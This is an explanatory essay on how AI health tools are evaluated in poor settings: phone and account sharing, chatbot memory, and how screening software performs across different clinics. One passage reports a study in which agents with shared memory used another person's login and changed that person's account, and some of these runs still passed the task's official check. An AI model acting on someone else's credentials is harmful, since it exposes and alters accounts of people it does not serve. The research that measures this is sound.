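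A test of the whole system would check whether the helper typed what the person wanted to ask, and whether the person understood what the model replied. Field evaluations often gather evidence only from the helper. The positive ratings of ASHABot, the WhatsApp assistant in Rajasthan, came from health workers, not from the families they visited. At the GxD hub event, Nilakshi Biswas, who had evaluated nine organisations' AI projects in India, also distinguished a tool's user from the person it should benefit. Urvashi Wattal of the health non-profit Khushi Baby described another chatbot for ASHAs, now available to 11,000 of them, whose replies improved after staff showed the women how to phrase questions. Training the helper can therefore improve the answers without changing the model.

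### Who looks at whose phone

Poverty is only one reason people share phones. Rangaswamy and Singh (2009), in *Personalizing the Shared Mobile Phone*, found that people shared about 40% of the 81 phones in 49 lower-middle-income households in Mumbai. Sharing was more common in homes with two phones (11 of 16) than in homes with one (5 of 19). In 17 of the 19 homes with one phone, the phone belonged to a man, and men often used their phones for business. One young woman, Rakshita, saved for ten months to buy a phone, which her family then used whenever she was at home. Giving households more phones would not necessarily give each person a private one.

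In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 young adults in Dhaka, 15 of them women, about the smartphones they owned and shared. Sixteen said a parent, relative or partner had taken their phone to inspect it, usually to see whom they had been contacting. Fourteen had lent their phone for a specific task, such as a game or a photograph, and found the borrower browsing their personal data. Fifteen said friends or family had misused something private.

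Thirteen participants normally locked their phones, but five said they had given other people the unlock pattern. Four used no locks and deleted everything personal instead. The team recruited partly by asking participants to suggest others who shared phones, so these counts illustrate what sharing involves but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Refusing to share a phone, or logging out before sharing it, can arouse suspicion. Ahmed and colleagues found this in a study in Bangladesh published in 2017, so in 2019 they tested a photo app with two passwords. One password opened an album that the owner was willing to show, and the other opened a hidden one. Over three weeks, no participant reported that anyone had found their hidden photos. But six participants had trouble remembering two passwords, and some women's partners were unhappy to learn that the app could hide pictures from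 them. If the app became well known, relatives could also demand the second password.

Women elsewhere in the region use similar methods. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) describes women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh locking individual apps, routinely deleting records and avoiding the phone when others were watching. Chakraborty and Garg (2025) found in *(Virtuous) Wives Don't Have Anything to Hide* that norms about hiding things still shape how married women in rural India experience digital privacy.

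Some of the women who used the menstrual-health chatbot in Lahore shared phones, mostly with their mothers, and relatives knew their passwords. Shahnawaz and colleagues put the chatbot on WhatsApp because the women relied on cheap data packages for social apps. This made it affordable, but probably also left intimate questions in an app that a relative might open.

### What a chatbot remembers about the wrong person

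People share chatbot accounts as well as phones. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared paid accounts, mostly for ChatGPT, and interviewed 36. They sorted the arrangements into four types by whether the owner also used the account and whether the users split the cost. Sixteen interviewees counted two users on their account, one counted ten, and three could not give a definite number. OpenAI's terms forbid sharing, so each account officially has one user. People have a stronger reason to share where a subscription costs half a month's average income, as it did in Sierra Leone.

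A shared account becomes riskier when the chatbot has a memory. Many chatbots save facts from past conversations and use them in later ones, so that the user does not have to repeat them. Evaluators test this by checking whether the model recalls the right fact at the right time. Suppose a young woman asks about an early pregnancy, and the next day her brother uses the account to ask about a painkiller. A model that warns him not to take ibuprofen "while pregnant" has recalled the fact correctly, but it has also revealed his sister's pregnancy to him. Memory can also make the advice wrong. If a father takes blood-pressure tablets and the chatbot saves this as a fact about "the user", it may later give his daughter advice meant for him.

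The risk depends on how evenly people use the account. If person i sends a share sᵢ of the messages, and every message is equally likely to leave a memory or to call one up, then:

chance that a memory belongs to someone else = 1 − Σ sᵢ²

If two people use an account equally, there is a 50% chance that a saved memory came from a different person than the one now writing. If one of them sends 80% of the messages, the chance is 32% (1 − 0.64 − 0.04). Most mismatched memories would be harmless, such as a preference for short answers, but a test with one simulated user per account would miss all of them.

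The nearest direct test concerns AI agents, which can log in to services and act for people. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a memory that several users share. They checked separately whether another person's login details reached the agent, whether the agent used them, and whether the other person's account changed as a result. In a stress test, the memory lacked the user's login details and presented someone else's as the user's. Seven agents used the wrong details in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. Some of these runs still passed the task's official check, so a score based on that check would have counted them as successes.

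Putting the owner's name on each stored login reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 otherwise identical runs. It also caused each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained no other people's details. The stress test made mistakes especially likely, so its rates do not apply to ordinary use.

The remedy might not work on a family phone. In the study, So and colleagues could label each login because they knew whose it was. When a mother and daughter use the same account, the software would put the same name on everything either of them says. The chatbot would have to ask whom a question concerns before using its memory, and a daughter with something to hide might not answer truthfully. The researchers did not test health facts or families, so both points are inferences.

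### Age checks, privacy tests and signs of distress

Three other kinds of evaluation also assume one person per account. We can infer how they are likely to fail from how people share phones and how the software works, but the studies of phone sharing did not measure these failures in chatbots.

A service can ask for a date of birth, check an identity document or estimate age from past conversations, but each method assigns one age to the whole account. In the Mumbai homes, children played games on their fathers' phones when the men came back from work. A chatbot on such a phone could correctly classify the owner as an adult and then give a 12-year-old the adult version. A child's homework questions could also lead the service to restrict a parent who needed frank advice about contraception. An age check that is 95% accurate for single-user accounts could therefore be wrong much more often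 about the person typing on a shared phone.

Privacy tests usually look for leaks to outsiders, such as by trying to make a model reveal another customer's data. But on a shared phone, the person most likely to read a woman's messages is a relative who already knows the password. The software treats the relative as the user, so opening the conversation history does not count as a leak. Deletion needs testing too. A woman who erases a conversation may believe it is gone, but if the chatbot has separately saved a fact from it, that fact can reappear in front of the person she was hiding it from.

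Some systems look for signs that a user may be suicidal or in danger. Signs that build up over several conversations are easier to miss if a brother's football questions come between them. Messages from two people can also look alarming together when neither person is at risk. Song and colleagues found that people on shared accounts changed what they did because others might look, so someone in distress may never write the sentence that would trigger detection. A correct detection can also do harm. If the service shows a message about domestic violence the next time anyone opens the account, the violent partner may read it.

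### Counting people by counting accounts

Usage studies often treat an account's history as one person's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who reported their own age and gender. This gives much better evidence about who asks what than records without personal details. But if a man's wife also uses his account, her questions count as his. Such sharing would make women seem to use ChatGPT less than they do, and would make men's and women's interests look more alike. The participants came from an online work platform and do not represent their countries, so this error could be larger or smaller among them than in the general population.

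Sharing has a large effect on rates of harm and benefit. Suppose 2,500 people use 1,000 accounts, an average of 2.5 each. In one month, 50 accounts receive a harmful answer and 600 receive a useful one. A company that counts accounts as users would report that 5% came to harm and 60% benefited. The true rates depend on how many people each answer affected:

| | Rate per account | If each answer affects one person | If each answer affects everyone on the account |
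|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 5% (50 of 1,000) | 2% (50 of 2,500) | 5% (125 of 2,500) |
| Benefit | 60% (600 of 1,000) | 24% (600 of 2,500) | 60% (1,500 of 2,500) |

The account-based rate is therefore the highest in each row, but the company could still underestimate the number of people harmed, because it counts 50 when there may be 125. The last column is also based on the average number of users per account, but accounts with more users probably send more messages and so have more chances to receive a bad answer. If the 50 affected accounts had five users each, up to 250 people could be harmed, or 10%.

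Sharing can also make a service look less useful than it is. If a service costs $5,000 a month to run and 2,500 people share its 1,000 accounts, it costs $5 per account but $2 per person. Sambasivan called this spread of benefits beyond a device's owner a multiplier effect. People who hear answers through a helper may not use the account at all, so even a count of everyone who types would miss them.

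Surveys may not solve the problem, because the account's owner is the easiest person to reach. Suppose 80% of the 1,000 owners find the chatbot helpful, but only 40% of the other 1,500 users do, perhaps because they get less time with it or avoid private questions. A survey of owners alone would report that 80% find it helpful, when the figure for all 2,500 users is 56%. Where men own most of the phones, the people left out would be mainly women.

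## Does accuracy measured in one clinic hold in another?

Chatbots are new to clinics, but software that reads medical images or patient records has been used for years, and researchers have tested some of these products in several places. A product that can tell sick patients from healthy ones in one clinic can often do so in another, though sometimes much less well. Even if it still tells them apart, it may reject many of the new clinic's photographs or raise the alarm at the wrong level of risk. If the disease is rarer there, most of its alarms may be false.

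### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage from diabetes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results can take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google developed an AI system that could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

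*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the system on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. An international panel of specialists provided the correct answers. On 25,326 photographs, the system's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

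These figures cover only photographs clear enough to grade. The researchers left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because the system, the local grader or both considered them ungradable. They acknowledge that this may have made the system look more accurate than it was. The panel also mainly reviewed photographs where the system and the grader disagreed, so a case that both had missed would usually have counted as healthy. After checking a sample of the photographs where the two agreed, the team estimated the system's true sensitivity at 86% and the graders' at 61%. The system was still much more sensitive than the graders, but it would miss about one case in seven instead of one in 33.

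In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied what happened when nurses used the system with patients. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics to observe and interview nurses. MIT Technology Review reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had designed it to reject low-quality images to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs that they believed showed healthy eyes.

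The system also had to upload each photograph for analysis, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. But when the system worked, it let nurses identify a problem at once, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

The third study looks much more encouraging. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system detected sight-threatening retinopathy with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and their sensitivity was lower (84.8%).

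### How all three results can be true

The 2019 validation measured how well the system judged usable photographs, whereas Beede and colleagues observed how often nurses could obtain one and how long a result took. A system can judge usable photographs very well and still work badly in a clinic. A stricter quality limit tends to raise accuracy on the remaining photographs, but it also increases the number of rejections.

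Suppose a system has 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity on gradable photographs but rejects one photograph in five as ungradable, at the same rate for sick and healthy eyes. Its accuracy across all patients then depends on what the clinic does about the rejected photographs.

| What happens after a rejection | Sick patients sent to a specialist | Healthy patients spared the trip |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator leaves the patient out of the count | 97% | 96% |
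| The clinic does nothing further | 78% | 97% |
| The clinic refers the patient | 98% | 77% |

The Thai clinics initially referred these patients, which is safe but sends many healthy people on an unnecessary journey. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team then improved the service without changing the model. Eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs alongside each patient's medical records and decided whether a visit was necessary.

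Beede did this fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance in clinics, which was probably the third study. That study screened patients between December 2018 and March 2020, so it is better seen as a test of the system with extra support than as proof that the earlier problems had gone away. It also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph.

Part of the fall from 97% to 91.4% sensitivity also comes from measuring different degrees of disease. For severe retinopathy or swelling in the centre of the retina, which is close to the third study's definition, sensitivity was 93.6% and specificity 98.2% in the 2019 validation. Compared this way, accuracy fell by only two or three points, although the earlier study counted photographs and the later one counted patients.

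The clinics referred 31.5% of patients for retinopathy, retinal swelling, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 16% of patients had sight-threatening disease and that the system would have flagged it in about 19%. The other referrals, about 13% of patients, must have been for milder disease, bad photographs or poor eyesight. Sensitivity and specificity for the main disease therefore give a poor estimate of how many patients a clinic will refer.

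In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) note that Thailand's ordinary graders are not retina specialists, so results might be worse if these graders did the second check. They add that slow internet, camera faults and operator errors still had no proven solutions. It was also unclear whether referred patients could get specialist care.

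### Who takes the photograph

Bad photographs are also common in rich countries. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia compared AI screening for retinopathy in nine primary care practices and two eye clinics, The Hospitalist reports. In primary care, where medical assistants took the photographs, 42.5% were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in the eye clinics, which had a trained ophthalmic photographer. Some of the primary care pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall, even though all the camera operators had been trained on the device.

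If the primary care practices did nothing about ungradable photographs, a system with 91.4% sensitivity on the rest would detect about 53% of sick patients (0.575 × 91.4%). The same system would detect about 78% in the eye clinics. More training would not help the model grade a photograph that misses the eye, but monitoring the operators or using a camera that aims itself might prevent such photographs.

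Differences between cameras could also affect accuracy. According to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, cameras in the Thai national programme range from 2 to 18 megapixels. The 2019 validation included several types of camera and still found high accuracy in every region, with sensitivity between 89% and 99%. This is good evidence that the system can work with different cameras, as long as the photograph is clear enough to grade.

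Disease rates also differed between the Philadelphia sites, where screening found more than mild retinopathy in 13% of primary care patients and 24% of eye clinic patients. Some of this difference may come from the missing photographs, but eye clinics also attract people with eye problems. Even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a positive result is more likely to be correct where the disease is more common.

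### Why more alarms are false when a disease is rare

A test's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are correct. It depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity, and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with the Thai system's sensitivity of 91.4% and specificity of 95.4%, and that 200 of them are sick. The system raises a correct alarm for about 183 of the sick people (0.914 × 200). It also raises a false alarm for 4.6% of the 800 healthy people, or about 37. Of the 220 alarms, 183 are correct, which is 83%. In general:

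positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a clinic where only 50 people in 1,000 are sick, the system raises about 46 correct alarms. It also raises 44 false alarms among the 950 healthy people, so only 51% of its alarms are correct.

| Prevalence | Correct alarms per 1,000 people | False alarms per 1,000 people | Positive predictive value |
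|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 183 | 37 | 83% |
| 10% | 91 | 41 | 69% |
| 5% | 46 | 44 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 46 | 17% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but a specialist who sees the referred patients would find it reliable in a clinic with 20% prevalence and a nuisance in one with 1%. A negative result is more reliable when the disease is rarer. About 2.2% of the people the software clears are sick at 20% prevalence, compared with about 0.5% at 5%.

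Real clinics may differ more than the table suggests, because sensitivity and specificity can also change. Patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so a test's sensitivity may be lower in a general practice. Specificity may also differ, because other illnesses that resemble the disease may be more common in one place than another.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that tells people when to go to hospital. Among the HealthBench conversations on emergency referral where physicians gave a clear verdict, about 31% were emergencies. Suppose a chatbot correctly identifies 90% of emergencies and 90% of the other cases. In those conversations, 80% of its emergency warnings would be correct. If only 2% of real users had an emergency, about 16% of its warnings would be correct. To estimate how many people a chatbot would send to hospital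 unnecessarily, evaluators therefore need to know how common emergencies are among its users.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that uses those records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Because the model relies on patient records, its accuracy depends on how a hospital records illness and treatment.

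Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

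Part of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while also saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The model may therefore have been reasonably good at predicting which patients would receive a billing code for sepsis, but doctors needed to know which patients were about to become dangerously ill.

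The original model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may have caused a similar problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order tells the doctor little. Such a model can score well on old records while giving almost no useful warning.

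The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the same model can perform very differently even within one organisation.

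But accuracy does not always drop much. Patel and colleagues also examined Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care. Its average AUC was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Some of the contrast may arise because hospitals can agree more easily on whether a patient died or moved to intensive care than on when sepsis began.

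Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a fairly simple formula, and a clinical definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ damage instead of the billing codes. Hospitals can adjust the model using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the systems fairly, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

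| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the original at all four systems, where the original's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84 and at most 14% of its alarms were correct. But the right threshold still varied widely. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37.

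Prevalence alone does not explain these differences. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alarms was correct there than at Michigan, because the model's specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and 83% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital. About 60% of MetroHealth's cases and 39% of Michigan's began in the emergency department.

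The sepsis study has an equivalent of ungradable photographs. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients without one who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These were 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan caught only 42% of all cases. An early warning might not have helped patients who were already so ill on arrival, but a hospital still shouldn't expect the model to flag 60% of everyone with sepsis.

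By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. The four-site study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Setting the threshold for tuberculosis software

Tuberculosis programmes use software that reads chest X-rays and gives each one a score. People whose X-rays score above a threshold provide a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which confirms whether they have the disease. A lower threshold finds more cases but requires more tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021, and approved six products in June 2025, as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports.

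A score from one tuberculosis detection product does not mean the same as a score from another. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 products on X-rays of 774 people in South Africa. The two best, Lunit and Nexus, both had AUCs near 0.9. But the median score of people without tuberculosis was 0.02 on Lunit and 0.25 on Nexus, so a threshold of 0.2 would clear most of them on Lunit and refer most of them on Nexus. Thresholds also differed between versions of the same product, so a software update could change how many people a clinic refers. The products were generally least accurate for older people and for people with HIV or a history of tuberculosis.

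*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières team chose the score above which software would refer people for tuberculosis testing. The team was screening people from a truck with an X-ray machine in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila. Before using the software, it ran 641 earlier X-rays through it. Radiologists had referred 35% of the people in that set for testing, and a threshold of about 27 would have referred the same share. The team started at 25 to avoid missing cases.

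The laboratory's capacity also affected the choice of threshold. The truck could screen up to 87 people a day, but the laboratory could accept samples from only 30 of them, or about 35%. In the first two weeks the software flagged 37.5% of the people screened, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team compared the scores with the laboratory results and raised the threshold again, to 32.

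The maker recommended a threshold of 60. The table shows how each option would have performed among people who scored at least 28 and gave a sample.

| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 (2%) |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 (26%) |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 avoided 402 tests and missed seven cases, or about 57 tests avoided per missed case. Raising it from 28 to 60 would have avoided only about 18 tests per missed case. The maker's threshold might suit a programme with very few tests, but the team considered missing a quarter of its cases unacceptable. The true number of missed cases would be higher at every threshold, because the table excludes people with tuberculosis who scored below 28.

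A much larger study in Uganda also found the maker's threshold too high for screening the general public. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used a different product to screen 52,835 people, many without symptoms. At the maker's threshold of 0.5, the product had an estimated sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90% but cut specificity to 84%. Setting separate thresholds by age and sex helped only slightly, increasing sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

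About 83% of the Ugandan participants scored below 0.1 and were not tested for tuberculosis. The researchers assumed that 0.1% of them had it. If the true figure were 0.3%, the software's sensitivity at the maker's threshold would be 66% instead of the estimated 79%. Small differences in the tuberculosis rate among people the software clears can therefore greatly change how many cases it misses.

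### One large test or a test in every clinic?

WHO's tuberculosis guideline says it is "essential to calibrate the threshold" for each setting and population, because accuracy varied substantially between places even with the same software and threshold. Wong, Currey and colleagues and Patel and colleagues likewise want hospitals to test Epic's models on their own patients. Datta, in *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, goes further and argues for continuous monitoring after deployment, because patients, equipment and staff change. He describes an X-ray system from a Delhi hospital that failed at a rural clinic with an older machine and no radiologist. He doesn't name the hospital or the system, or give figures for the failure, so the story is only an illustration.

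Alternatively, a national programme or an independent body could run one large test and share the result. The best recent evidence for this approach comes from north-east London, where researchers compared eight retinopathy systems on 201,438 screening visits, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Among people with no visible retinopathy, false-positive rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4% across the systems, but each system's results typically varied by less than two percentage points across groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. In a US comparison of seven algorithms on veterans' photographs, sensitivity also varied widely, from 51% to 86%.

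A single clinic would have had too few patients to run the English test. Only about 1% of the 201,438 visits (1,978) involved the most advanced form of retinopathy, so a clinic that screens 2,000 people a year would see about 20 such cases. Measuring sensitivity for more common disease also takes many patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, a clinic that screens 1,000 people has 50 cases. When a system detects 91% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 83% to 99%. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 350 cases, which means screening 7,000 patients.

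However, the English result cannot show how the same systems would perform in a Thai clinic. England's programme widens patients' pupils with drops before photographing their eyes, and trained staff grade the pictures under a national quality scheme. The Thai programme often uses cameras designed to work without drops. The English test is strong evidence that a patient's ethnicity makes little difference to these systems, but it provides little evidence about the effects of dark rooms, rushed nurses or slow uploads. Adding more sites to a central test helps only if some of them share the next clinic's conditions.

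A model still needs testing after it has been adjusted to a hospital. All four health systems in the Epic study had adjusted the new version using their own records, yet its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%. The researchers could not say how the model would have performed without the adjustment.

The strongest case is for testing both centrally and locally, using each test for what it can measure. A central test can compare products and measure how often they miss rare, serious disease. A clinic can count how many photographs the system rejects, how many people it refers and how many of those turn out to be sick. The Manila team showed that local testing is feasible in a poor district by choosing its first threshold from 641 old X-rays and revising it using routine results. But it had outside help, including a charity that bought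 two more laboratory machines and hired technicians to run them.

A clinic cannot detect missed cases from these routine counts. If a larger share of referred people turn out to be sick, the software may have become more accurate, or the threshold may be too high and the programme may be finding only the obvious cases. In Manila, the share of laboratory tests that were positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4% after the team raised the threshold to 32, while the share of all screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. A clinic can look for missed cases by testing some of the people the software clears, but this takes many tests when the disease is rare. In Uganda, testing 1,000 people who scored below 0.1 would find, on average, one case if the researchers' assumption was right and three if the higher figure was, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

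Small clinics could pool their results to get enough cases. Seven clinics with 50 cases each would together have the 350 needed for a margin of 3 points. But the pooled figure would hide a clinic with an unusually bad camera or an unusually difficult group of patients. Each clinic would therefore still have to count its own rejected photographs and referrals, and check those counts again whenever the software or the camera changes.

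## What happens when the help that a test counts on is missing?

When screening software refers a patient or a chatbot tells a user to see a doctor, someone else has to provide the care. Most tests stop before then and count the referral as a success. HealthBench gives credit for advice to seek care, and the eye-screening studies gave it for flagged photographs. Other tests give similar credit for naming a helpline, or assume that a trained person will check the result. These results hold only if the service exists and the person can reach and afford it. A free hospital may be a day's journey away, and a closer private clinic may charge more than the patient earns in a month.

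### From a result to treatment

Public health researchers were measuring such losses long before AI evaluations existed. *Effective Coverage in Health Systems* (Karim and de Savigny, 2023) traces the idea to T. Tanahashi of the World Health Organization, who in 1978 objected to judging a health service mainly by how many people had access to it. He proposed measuring several stages, including whether the service is available, whether people can get to it, whether they make a first visit and whether they keep coming. In 1985 Peter Tugwell and colleagues turned a similar list into a calculation. They took the probability of passing each step among people who had passed the previous one, and multiplied these probabilities to get the share of people who benefit.

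For AI screening, a simple version is:

people treated = people with the disease × share referred × share of those who attend × share of those who then get treatment

Modest losses at each step produce a large loss overall. If each of five steps succeeds for 72% of the people who reach it, only 19% get through all five, and perfecting one step raises this to just 27%. Karim and de Savigny report that studies often find a treatment benefits fewer than 20% of the people who need it, even when the treatment itself works more than 80% of the time. In 2006 Tugwell's team showed that the losses are much larger for the poorest people.

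Suppose 1,000 people with sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy are screened. A fifth of them have unreadable photographs, and the clinic refers all 200 as a precaution. The software flags 91.4% of the other 800, matching its sensitivity in the Thai primary care study, so the clinic refers 931 people in total. If half of them attend (an invented figure), 466 see a specialist.

At 50% attendance, software that never missed a case would get only 34 more people to a specialist, while raising attendance to 60% would get 93 more there. A programme might therefore save more people's sight by paying bus fares than by buying a better model. Not everyone who sees a specialist gets treated, either. If 70% of those who attended were treated (another invented figure), the programme would treat 326 of the original 1,000.

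### How many people attend

In 2022, Yuan and Lee wrote in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* that on-the-spot results might make patients more likely to attend, but that this was unproven. There is now better evidence for this effect, although attendance varies greatly.

One of the lowest attendance rates comes from Punjab, India. Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, screened 390 people aged 60 and over and referred 159. A month later, only 23 of the 159 (14.5%) had gone for an eye examination. The study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed some health facilities and discouraged hospital visits. The team also counted 31 people it couldn't reach by phone as not attending, but even if all 31 had gone, attendance would have been only 34%.

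The reasons for not going included a lack of family support (21 people), a belief that their eyes were fine (17) and the harvest (14). Only four named the cost of treatment, but cost and distance came up more often in longer interviews. One patient who had gone for care needed injections at another hospital and could not afford them because that hospital was so far from home. Others gave up after one or two visits because their appointments at the specialist hospital were delayed.

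A trial in Tanzania, described in the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, tested whether a faster result helps. It divided 2,378 people at 24 hospitals into two groups. One group received an AI result and face-to-face counselling at once. The other heard by phone after a health worker had graded the photographs, typically two to four weeks later according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Among people who needed a specialist, 35.9% of the AI group attended within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. If the eight weeks ran from the screening, the second group had less time to attend after hearing the result, which may explain part of the difference. The face-to-face counselling may also have contributed.

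A smaller trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the effect of getting results quickly. It is one of six studies reviewed in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026). AI decided who needed a referral in both groups. Attendance was 51.5% in the group told immediately and 39.6% in the group told three to five days later, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

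Across all six studies, people were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty, partly because the studies differ so much and most added reminders, phone calls or education. The comparison groups also differ. In a US trial of young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 the AI referred (64%) saw a specialist, compared with 18 of the 83 referred routinely without screening (22%). About the same number of people attended in each group, and the AI's advantage was that its referrals went to people with signs of disease.

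The highest attendance rate comes from Thailand. In *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*, Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2025) alternated weekly between AI and human grading at a community hospital for 32 weeks. In the AI weeks, the software referred 201 of 645 patients, and a retina specialist who reviewed the photographs remotely agreed with 129 of the referrals. Of those 129 patients, 115 (89.1%) attended. They had received text-message reminders, and the referral hospital was in the same province.

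It is less clear how much the AI contributed. Leigh and colleagues give the attendance rate in the human-grading weeks as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another. Both follow from the trial's counts. In those weeks, 175 patients needed a further examination. Staff referred 11 immediately, and eight went. The other 164 got an appointment with a visiting ophthalmologist, and 116 came, so 124 of 175 attended, or 70.9%. The ophthalmologist then referred 11 of these patients for other eye conditions, and nine went. Counting only the actual referrals gives 17 of 22, or 77.3%. This is the fairer comparison with 89.1%, but with only 22 people the difference could be due to chance. The trial's registration, as copied by Syfrah (2021), also lists random assignment, but the trial alternated the type of screening by week, so staff could know in advance which type a patient would get.

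The table replaces the invented 50% with these measured rates. The studies defined disease differently and had different follow-up periods, so the table shows the range of rates and does not rank the countries.

| Setting | Attendance after referral | Specialist visits if a clinic refers 931 people |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab, AI screening during the pandemic | 14.5% | 135 |
| Tanzania, result by phone | 18.2% | 169 |
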